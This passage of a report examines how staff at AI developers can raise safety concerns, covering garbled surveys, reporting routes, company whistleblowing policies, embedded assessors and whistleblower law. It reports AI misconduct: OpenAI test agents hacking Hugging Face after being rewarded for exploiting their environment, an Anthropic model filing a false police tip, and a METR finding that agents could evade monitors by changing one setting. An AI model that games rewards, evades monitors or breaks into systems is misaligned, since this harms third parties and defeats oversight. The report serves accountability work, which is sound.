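Hard garbling is a way to ask such questions more safely. Before anyone answers, software randomly selects a fixed share of people whose answers it will record as "yes" whatever they say. It records everyone else's answers unchanged. Anyone with a recorded "yes" can therefore always say that the software produced it.

Suppose an outside surveyor asks 200 staff, chosen at random from a much larger company, whether they withheld a safety concern in the past year. The software sets one answer in five to "yes", and the results show 64 people, or 32 percent, recorded as "yes". The surveyor knows how many of these to expect from the software alone and can work backwards:

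estimated share = (recorded share − garbling rate) / (1 − garbling rate)

= (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 15%

So about 30 of the 200 withheld a concern. If the chief executive got hold of the names, there would be only a 47 percent chance (30 / 64) that any given person recorded as answering "yes" had withheld one.

This method makes the estimate less precise. The estimate of 15 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 7 and 23 percent. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been about 5 points. Having the software set exactly 40 answers to "yes", instead of drawing separately for each person, reduces the margin to between 5 and 6 points.

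But if the software sets exactly two answers to "yes" in every team of ten, a team with three recorded as "yes" must include at least one person who chose that answer. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) suggests separate random draws where leaks and retaliation are especially worrying. Under an unaccountable leader, the wider margin of error is probably worth accepting.

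Garbling protects staff best when few of them have withheld a concern. If 2 percent had, 9 percent of recorded "yes" answers would be true, compared with 83 percent if half had. In the second case, though, the chief executive would have to punish half the company to punish everyone who had withheld a concern.

Hard garbling should also help by making lies less protective. In an ordinary survey, a frightened engineer can keep herself safe by answering "no", but hard garbling changes one "no" in five to a "yes". Boudreau and colleagues show in their model that both effects push people towards answering truthfully.

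### What Bangladeshi garment workers reported

Boudreau and colleagues tested the method with a garment maker in Bangladesh that employed more than 25,000 people. Interviewers from an independent research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to either direct questions or hard garbling with a rate of one in five. Interviewers explained the garbling to the second group and promised that nobody who said "yes" would be the only one.

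| Harassment by a supervisor | Workers who reported it in the standard survey | Increase from hard garbling | Estimate from all garbled surveys | Share that the company's own channels would have detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (up 45%) | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (up 290%) | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (up 271%) | 7.7% | 1.9% |

Reports of every kind of harassment rose by between 4 and 5 percentage points. The percentage increases differ so much mainly because very few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when interviewers asked directly.

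Going by the last two columns, the company's own channels would have picked up about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment, and about a sixth of the physical harassment. The true shares may be even lower, since some workers probably stayed silent under hard garbling too.

Confusion about the procedure does not seem to explain why hard garbling raised reports. The garment workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, and 8.8 percent got at least one of two questions about the procedure wrong. When the researchers counted everyone who got one wrong as having answered "no", hard garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. Hearing the procedure explained did not merely put people at ease, either. Interviewers afterwards asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and workers who had just been through hard garbling were no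 more likely to say yes, which suggests they understood that the protection had ended.

Two other ways of building trust had less effect. Interviewers first chatted with some workers about family and hobbies, and did not ask others which team they were in. Neither approach had a clear effect by itself, though there were signs that both helped when combined with hard garbling.

The survey also found that about 72 percent of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, so dismissing every offending supervisor was hardly feasible. In teams where one worker reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8 percent, so a company that waits for a second complaint before acting would miss most cases. Technical faults may be different, because several engineers often know about the same one.

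These results may not carry over to an AI developer for other reasons too. The workers described things that had happened to them, while an engineer with a faulty grading script has to decide whether it counts as a failure. The garment maker's senior managers also wanted to know the answer. An unaccountable leader who does not want to know can refuse the survey or demand the file that shows which answers the software set. Someone outside the leader's control would have to hold that file, and staff would have to believe that this was the case.

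Garbled answers also justify only mild action against individuals. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests training or a closer annual review for a manager named in a garbled report, and further investigation before anyone is dismissed. Similarly, if an AI developer's board learned that 15 percent of staff had withheld a safety concern, it would have reason to investigate but would not know which test to examine.

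*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a plan for a larger trial that should show how much garbling people need. It would survey 5,377 workers at several Bangladeshi factories using different garbling rates. The survey also includes questions about fatal accidents, where the researchers expect garbling to make no difference. This would be a useful check that garbling reveals secrets rather than simply making people say yes more often.

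### Why dice work less well than software

In randomised response, an older version of this idea, the person answering garbles her own answer. She rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. Her "yes" therefore shouldn't prove that the true answer is yes.

But she can ignore the die. If she rolls a one and has nothing to admit, she will still say "no" if she thinks her boss may hold a "yes" against her. Once enough people do this, the remaining "yes" answers come mostly from people with something to admit, who are no longer protected and so have good reason to say "no" as well. In theory, the survey ends up no better than a direct question. The results also can't be corrected, because nobody knows how many people followed the die. Software avoids both problems because it records its share of "yes" answers even if everyone says "no".

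In laboratory experiments, Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, found that hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as they had predicted, but that randomised response worked much better than expected. People evidently do not work out the theory's conclusion immediately. In further experiments, where people could learn from others' experience, their behaviour moved to what the theory predicted.

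A company that repeats its survey every year gives staff that opportunity to learn. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations cannot rely on randomised response. Dice may still be better for a single survey by a stranger, because staff can see their own die but have to trust whoever runs the software.

False accusations caused a small but persistent error in the laboratory estimates, and Boudreau and colleagues assumed in their calculations that nobody made any. That assumption seems reasonable for sexual harassment in a Bangladeshi factory, where the stigma is severe, but it is less obviously safe at a company whose staff are arguing bitterly about its direction.

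### When an investigation gives away the sender

A survey gives an overall number, but somebody eventually has to investigate a particular failure, and this can expose the person who reported it. Suppose the engineer tells an outside auditor about the grading script, and the auditor asks to see it the next morning. Because only three people knew about the fault, the chief executive can guess who reported it without seeing the report.

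Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that auditors choose partly at random what to inspect, so that no inspection proves that anyone complained. They measure the protection by δ, the most that one report can change the probability of any set of inspections. If δ is 0.1, seeing every inspection raises a chief executive's chance of guessing correctly whether somebody filed a particular report by at most 5 percentage points, for instance from 50 to 55 percent.

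Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, inspecting a random team most of the time and the most-reported team otherwise, is nearly useless when the protection is strong. With ten teams, an auditor who ignores the reports will miss the most-reported team 90 percent of the time. An auditor who uses the obvious method with δ at 0.1 will still miss it at least 80 percent of the time. An auditor does better by adding random noise to a running count of each team's reports and inspecting the team with the highest total. This works well if one team attracts many more reports than the others.

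It does little for an engineer who reports alone. A guarantee that one report cannot change the chance of an inspection by more than 10 points also limits how much her report can achieve. In terms of the earlier rule, it lowers q, her risk of retaliation, but also keeps p low, where p is the chance that her report achieves anything. It suits problems that many people report over months. If a release is two days away, she may prefer an auditor who acts on her report at once, even if that makes her more likely to be discovered.

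Routine random inspections are useful in any case, because they give some cover to people who report, and they find the faults an assessor needs for the last measure in the table.

### Asking staff at AI developers

Two surveys have asked AI workers about staying silent about concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the one with the more alarming result, by Movchan Agency. In that survey, 82 percent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing shares.

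Those reasons fit what staff at AI developers stand to lose, but the 82 percent figure should carry little weight. The question covered doubts about a product's accuracy and capability as well as its safety, so a worker who thought the marketing department was exaggerating could truthfully answer yes. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of a few frontier developers. And because the figure counts people who have ever kept quiet, it can't be used to work out how many failures they kept quiet about.

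AIWI, the group that supports insiders at AI companies, designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what concerns they know of, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which routes they could use. In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting answers and had not yet published its report.

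The survey should give a better idea of why staff stay silent than of how many do, because people choose whether to take part, and those with a grievance or a strong interest in the subject are more likely to do so. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. This probably makes people more willing to answer, but it also means nobody can use the results to judge a particular chief executive.

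AIWI also has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. It plans to ask questions that only insiders could answer and to look for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. On its page, AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. There may be an innocent explanation, but the people with the most to hide are the most likely to notice the contradiction. A hard-garbled question about withheld concerns would suit this survey well if enough people answered it.

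Private conversations sometimes show how widely staff share a concern. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned about the pace of AI development, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Leaders already knew about this general worry, so this was not strictly silence. But an outsider who counted only public warnings would have underestimated how many people agreed with Coxon.

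### Outside inquiries in 2026

An outside inquiry into one serious failure can test whether a company's internal reporting worked, if the investigators are allowed to ask about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

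OpenAI then let in three investigators: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all. They took no payment and said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

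The investigation was originally planned for two days. According to METR (2026), OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and then to provide fuller records after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the return visits also show how much an inquiry depends on the company it is investigating, because the investigators could look for gaps only in the records OpenAI had selected.

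Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the inquiry, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated itself. The inquiry was also not intended to find out what staff had known. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

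Those earlier weeks matter most for judging internal reporting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Perhaps nobody looked at the records of that run at the time, in which case OpenAI failed to detect the problem. Or an engineer may have noticed but thought it was normal, or told a manager who did nothing. The public evidence does not show which happened.

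OpenAI's own account of the whole episode, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that the company studied why its safeguards had failed and asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR assessed the company's assurances rather than a particular incident. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. The public version omitted some of the examples METR saw, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker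 than someone reading only that version would suppose.

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it did no evident harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable.

A two-month delay could reflect different failures. If Anthropic discovered the tip after eight weeks and told the police the next day, its monitoring was poor but its staff reported promptly. If an employee saw the tip in the first week and managers and lawyers then passed the news among themselves for seven weeks, the monitoring worked and the delay came from internal reporting. To distinguish these cases, an inquiry needs four dates: when the failure happened, when an employee first knew, when someone with the power to act found out, and when the company told the people affected.

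## Choosing a reporting route that the leader does not control

Large companies usually offer several other reporting routes to an employee whose warning gets stuck between managers and lawyers, but most of these routes answer to the chief executive. To find out which ones do, the employee needs to know who appoints the recipient, who can close the case, and whether anyone could work out who sent the report.

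The table lists answers to these questions for the engineer who found the faulty grading script. The answers describe a typical company, so she would have to check each one at her own.

| Route | Who appoints the recipient | Who can close the case | Could the leader identify her? | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Management | The manager | Yes | The manager signed off the test and softens the report |
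| Safety team | Management | The head of safety | Usually | The team answers to executives whose launch it would delay |
| Legal department | The chief executive | The top lawyer | Usually | Lawyers act for the company and treat the report as a liability |
| Anonymous hotline | Management | Compliance staff | Not from the software, but often from the details | The report returns to people who work for the chief executive |
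| Ombudsperson | The company, often on a fixed contract | The ombudsperson, who can only advise | Only if she agrees or the details point to her | Nobody has to follow the advice |
| Board committee | Whoever controls the board | The committee | Only if a member tells | It meets rarely and gets its facts from executives |
| Embedded assessor | An outside organisation that the company has let in | The assessor settles the finding, the company the remedy | Possibly, since colleagues see who talks to whom | The company limits what the assessor may see or publish |
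| Regulator | The government | The regulator | Possibly, once it starts asking questions | It acts slowly and only within its legal remit |
| Press | A newspaper or broadcaster | Nobody | Often, by tracing who opened the documents | Readers do not understand the fault, or the company hunts for the source |

Managers, safety staff, company lawyers and the people who read hotline reports all work for the chief executive. A hotline hides the engineer's name from them, but they still decide how to respond. An ombudsperson, who hears complaints in confidence and tries to settle them, may be independent enough to tell the chief executive the truth but cannot delay a release. A board committee may be able to delay one if its members do not depend on the chief executive for their seats. A committee at OpenAI could conceivably meet that condition, but one at SpaceX hardly could, because Musk's votes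 elect the directors.

Most people report inside the company first, and some suffer retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that the person had reported internally first in 75 percent of successful cases and in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the regulator documented. These figures describe different groups, so the true difference in risk could be quite different from what a direct comparison suggests. If they described the same people, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). A company can also hardly punish someone for a report it has not heard about. Still, the figures support AIWI's advice that insiders see a lawyer before raising anything, even internally.

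Going to the press can harden a leader's position. The Meta executive Andrew Bosworth told staff that people expect a leak to force change, but that "the opposite is more likely" (quoted in US senator Grassley's 2026 letter to Meta about alleged retaliation). Bosworth had an obvious interest in staff believing this, and OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements within six days, which is a strong counterexample.

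### OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy applies to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, but mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. The policy sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers or other people, and the examples include gaps in the launch process.

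The engineer's report could count as either a safety concern or a report of misconduct. Breaking a company policy on AI safety is misconduct only if it is intentional. Her colleague made an honest mistake, so she would be raising a safety concern. If an executive then learned of the mistake and announced a pass anyway, she could argue that the matter had become misconduct.

Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline. For safety concerns, OpenAI recommends ordinary discussion first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone uncomfortable with that can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which the same team runs.

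OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify an anonymous sender, and the compliance team can ask the sender questions through the system without learning their name. But people could still guess who reported the grading script, because only three people knew about it.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two working days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and promises an update within 30 days in normal circumstances. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". After complaints of retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. These deadlines are an improvement on late 2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey of AI developers, that its policy set no specific timelines.

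Safety concerns have no deadline. The compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. The team may conclude that those people are handling the matter adequately. It may also pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal committee that advises those leaders), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

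This procedure is reasonable for a disagreement about how much risk to accept, since an investigator could not settle that by interviewing witnesses. It is poorly suited to a broken script, because there is a fact to establish and the engineer has only two days.

The policy has no separate route for a concern about a senior executive. The conflict check should keep a report away from the person accused, and OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. But the company does not explain who the "appropriate manager" would be if the chief executive were accused. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that investigators could examine senior managers without asking management, and that staff could report to a board member or committee. The policy does not list that reporting option.

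OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a careful manager who wanted to retaliate would do it through a performance review. The policy also lets staff go to a government agency without telling the company, but it lists leaks to the media as misconduct that staff should report, so if an engineer went to a journalist, her colleagues would be expected to report her.

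### What the other developers publish

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six developers it was tracking, only OpenAI had done so, and only after the scandal over its exit agreements. According to The Information, one unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic published a policy that December, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so all of them should have one, whether or not they publish their policies.

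| Developer | What outsiders can read | Date | Institute's score for policy quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework only | First published December 2025; graded version March 2026 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | First published October 2024; revised January 2026 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | No dedicated policy by June 2026 | 5.6 |
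| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Code dated 2024; whistleblower policy open only to those it covers | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats | No policy by June 2026 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies it has not published. AIWI explains that staff can report anonymously through software from the hotline provider NAVEX, and that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

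According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic had promised in its safety framework that such reports could reach one or more directors. The president is a director, so the arrangement satisfies the promise in the narrowest sense. The directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be much better recipients because the founders did not choose them.

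Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for breaches of its own safety framework. Every report would end up with an internal governance team, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk. All of them work for Mark Zuckerberg, and a chief AI officer is responsible for the models that the reports would criticise. xAI told the institute in late 2025 that staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority, and only the last of these is outside Elon Musk's control.

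In the same survey, Google DeepMind said its policy was public and cited Google's code of conduct. The institute disagreed because the code only outlines the channels, and the detailed policies are internal.

### What the ratings measure

The institute's scores look more exact than they are. It rated each company on 29 items, such as whether the policy forbids specific kinds of retaliation, and gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean that a company's system is bad or that it is secret. Google publishes almost nothing about its system but scored 5.6, slightly higher than OpenAI, whose policy is public. Google's score is based mainly on its own survey answers.

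Some individual scores seem inconsistent with the documents. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the January policy describes it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had given OpenAI 10 on the same item. Correcting the zero would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, perhaps because of the survey answer about board members. The policy has no such channel, so correcting both scores would leave the overall score unchanged.

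The "ombudsperson" item is also easy to misread. The institute awards points if an outside provider operates the reporting channel, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each got 10. But at Anthropic, the outside provider supplies the software, and a co-founder receives the reports.

Stelling and colleagues graded something narrower, the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, on 65 criteria that included speak-up culture. On speak-up culture, Anthropic got 90 percent, xAI 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Its separate Raising Concerns Policy does promise that, so its score is low partly because only the framework was graded. The choice of document also made a large difference for xAI, which got 75 percent here but 1.0 out of 10 from the institute. Its framework commits to protecting whistleblowers,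 but the company has published nothing about how it would do so.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do. The institute assesses conduct separately, and Meta's conduct is worse than its policy score of 4.7 suggests. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta staff deciding whether to report will probably give her case more weight than the code of conduct.

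The Future of Life Institute would also like to see an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in two years. This evidence would be far more informative than another policy. All five developers scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and have outsiders review it. If it publishes the results, it will be the first AI company to do so, according to AIWI.

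### Reports that wait for a match

An information escrow deals with the fear of being the only person to complain. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in a 2012 law review article, *Information Escrows*, largely with sexual harassment in mind. A person deposits a sealed, dated report with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if somebody else reports the same individual. Until then, nobody reads it. Some American universities later used software called Callisto that matches reports of sexual assault in this way.

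Suppose a manager has harassed ten people, and each has a 5 percent chance of complaining alone. The chance that anyone complains is 40 percent, and whoever does will probably be the only one. If an escrow raises each person's chance of depositing a report to 20 percent, the chance of at least two reports is 62 percent. The accusers then support one another, and the manager cannot dismiss any of them as a lone troublemaker.

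The same arrangement would be little help to the engineer because only two other people know about the grading script. If each has a 20 percent chance of depositing a report, the chance of a match with hers is 36 percent (1 − 0.8²), and lower if they must do so within two days. Without a match by then, the company would release the model while her report sat unread. She could ask the escrow to pass her report on after a day even without a match, but that would be the same as filing an ordinary report a day late.

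Matching also provides corroboration that she does not need. In a harassment case, people's accounts may be the only evidence, so a second accuser adds a great deal. But anybody with access can rerun the grading script, and a second report would add almost nothing to the result. The software might also fail to match two reports of the same fault, because one engineer might describe a truncated answer and another a suspiciously low score.

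Escrows could still be useful at an AI developer for repeated misconduct by one person. If a director asks five teams to leave awkward results out of their summaries, each team sees one small request that may not seem worth a complaint, but together the requests form a pattern. A threshold of two reports would miss many cases, as the survey of Bangladeshi garment workers showed, so an escrow should supplement routes that act on a single report. Somebody outside the leader's control also has to hold it, or staff will reasonably assume that the leader can open it.

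### Assessors who work inside the company

Embedded assessors can check a technical report at once because they work inside the developer with roughly an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers host such assessors continuously. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American plant.

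In one of the two trials so far, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For example, the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid them entirely if a single setting was changed. Anthropic fixed another fault within 24 hours. But the arrangement was a one-off, and METR's public report describes no procedure for responding if Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness.

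The second trial was METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk has expressed general support.

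Reporting to an assessor appeals to staff because the assessor can verify a report without anyone sending a document out of the building. If the assessor interviews every member of the testing team, the engineer can mention the script without drawing attention to herself. The assessor can then open the script, regrade the stored answers and report the result as a finding of the assessment.

Her case shows a gap in the proposal. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models are aligned. Tests of dangerous capabilities are listed only as possible additions, so an assessor with the minimum remit might have no right to look at a pathogen test. They do want developers to grant requests for further relevant information unless the developers can give a specific reason to refuse.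 An agreement could go further and let assessors follow up any safety concern that an employee brings them.

Assessors also need somewhere to take a finding that the company ignores. Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved findings would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but expect this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, because companies might refuse to host assessors who could report them to the government. They leave open how serious a concern must be before it is escalated.

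Where the leader controls the board, as at Meta and xAI, the government is the only one of these recipients outside the leader's control. Agreements at such companies should include the government as a recipient from the start, though these companies have the least reason to accept that. The overseer at the Millstone nuclear plant had influence because the company could not restart its reactors without the regulator's permission, whereas an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement.

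The other weakness is that the findings may not be published in full. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood allowed it to remove any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's wider report on risks at several developers, which includes the Anthropic trial, omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, so the public would learn only that an assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would be most useful to the companies with the worst results.

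Amodei has proposed tighter limits, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The exemption for commercially sensitive material weakens this proposal, since news of an invalid safety test is commercially sensitive almost by definition. Charnock and colleagues would have assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and state whether each removal affects their conclusions. This last rule would take little effort to follow, and readers would at least know when to be suspicious.

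### Secrets and candour

AI developers object that outside reporting routes could expose trade secrets. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on these grounds. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects.

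The worry is legitimate, because a stolen model or a detailed set of questions about pathogens could do great harm, but a failure report seldom needs to contain either. The engineer can explain in two sentences that the script graded only the first few lines of each answer, without revealing the questions, the answers or how the model works. For assessors, who see much more, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, limits on copying, background checks and a waiting period before joining a competitor. Similar rules already govern bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. An official assessor is also safer for staff to talk to than an informal contact at an outside safety group, the kind of contact that featured in OpenAI's dispute with Mikita Balesni.

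The objection about candour is harder to answer. If an outsider reads internal messages and sits in on meetings, people may write less down and move awkward conversations elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues concede that staff may censor themselves. Dutch air traffic controllers similarly reported less after three colleagues were prosecuted.

However, those controllers were afraid of prosecution. Where outsiders have examined an organisation without seeking to punish its staff, staff have kept reporting problems internally. At Millstone, staff took more concerns to the company under the independent overseer. Neither case comes from an AI developer, and Millstone's managers had been ordered to encourage reports. Still, the cases suggest that an assessor should report faults in systems and decisions, and leave the discipline of individual engineers to somebody else. The assessor would still examine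 the chief executive's decisions, because nobody inside the organisation can.

With two days to go, the engineer can use more than one route. She can write to her manager and the head of safety in the same message, so that each knows the other has received it. She should keep the evidence on the company's systems, because OpenAI, for example, treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects it. If nobody has ordered a rerun by the next morning, she can go to the compliance team, ask in writing that the board's safety committee see her report, and tell an embedded assessor if the company has one. She should speak to a lawyer before contacting anyone outside the company. A regulator will probably not stop the release in time, but it will have a dated record that the chief executive cannot delete, which will matter if the company then announces that the model passed.

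## Checking what the law protects at AI developers

A lawyer advising the engineer would first work out which laws protect her. Whistleblower laws look much alike, so the same questions apply to each: whom does it cover, which dangers count, who may receive the report, who must prove what if the company dismisses her afterwards, and what does she get if she wins?

| | California's SB 53 | New York's general whistleblower law | European Union | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
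|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | Current version since January 2022 | For breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | No |
| Who | Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents; all employees for breaches of law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, directors, relatives at risk | Current and former employees and contractors |
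| Which dangers | Catastrophic risks; breaches of law | Substantial and specific dangers to the public; breaches of law | Breaches of EU law | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law; weak security against theft |
| Recipients | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, then public bodies | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the press | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
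| Proof | She shows that the report contributed; the company must show it would have acted anyway | She shows that the company acted because of the report | She shows a report and a harm; the company must justify itself | As in California |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Varies by country | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

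### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in, and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

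Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York does this, and Britain has done it since 1998, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London. American laws of this kind usually require the danger to be "substantial and specific". Federal law has used that phrase for government employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

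Legislators can also turn a company's safety promises into legal duties, so that staff can report a broken promise as a violation. California does some of both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as having passed both. All five developers in this report have very probably passed both by now.

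Only a "covered employee" can claim protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that this could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The engineer tests models for dangerous knowledge, so she probably qualifies. Contractors do not qualify, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

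The risk must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, complaining that legislators had "winnowed down" the protections.

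The engineer's test concerns pathogens, a kind of danger the law covers. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a specific and substantial danger, and she knows only that nobody has tested the model properly. The company's lawyers could argue that the lack of a proper test does not show that the model is dangerous.

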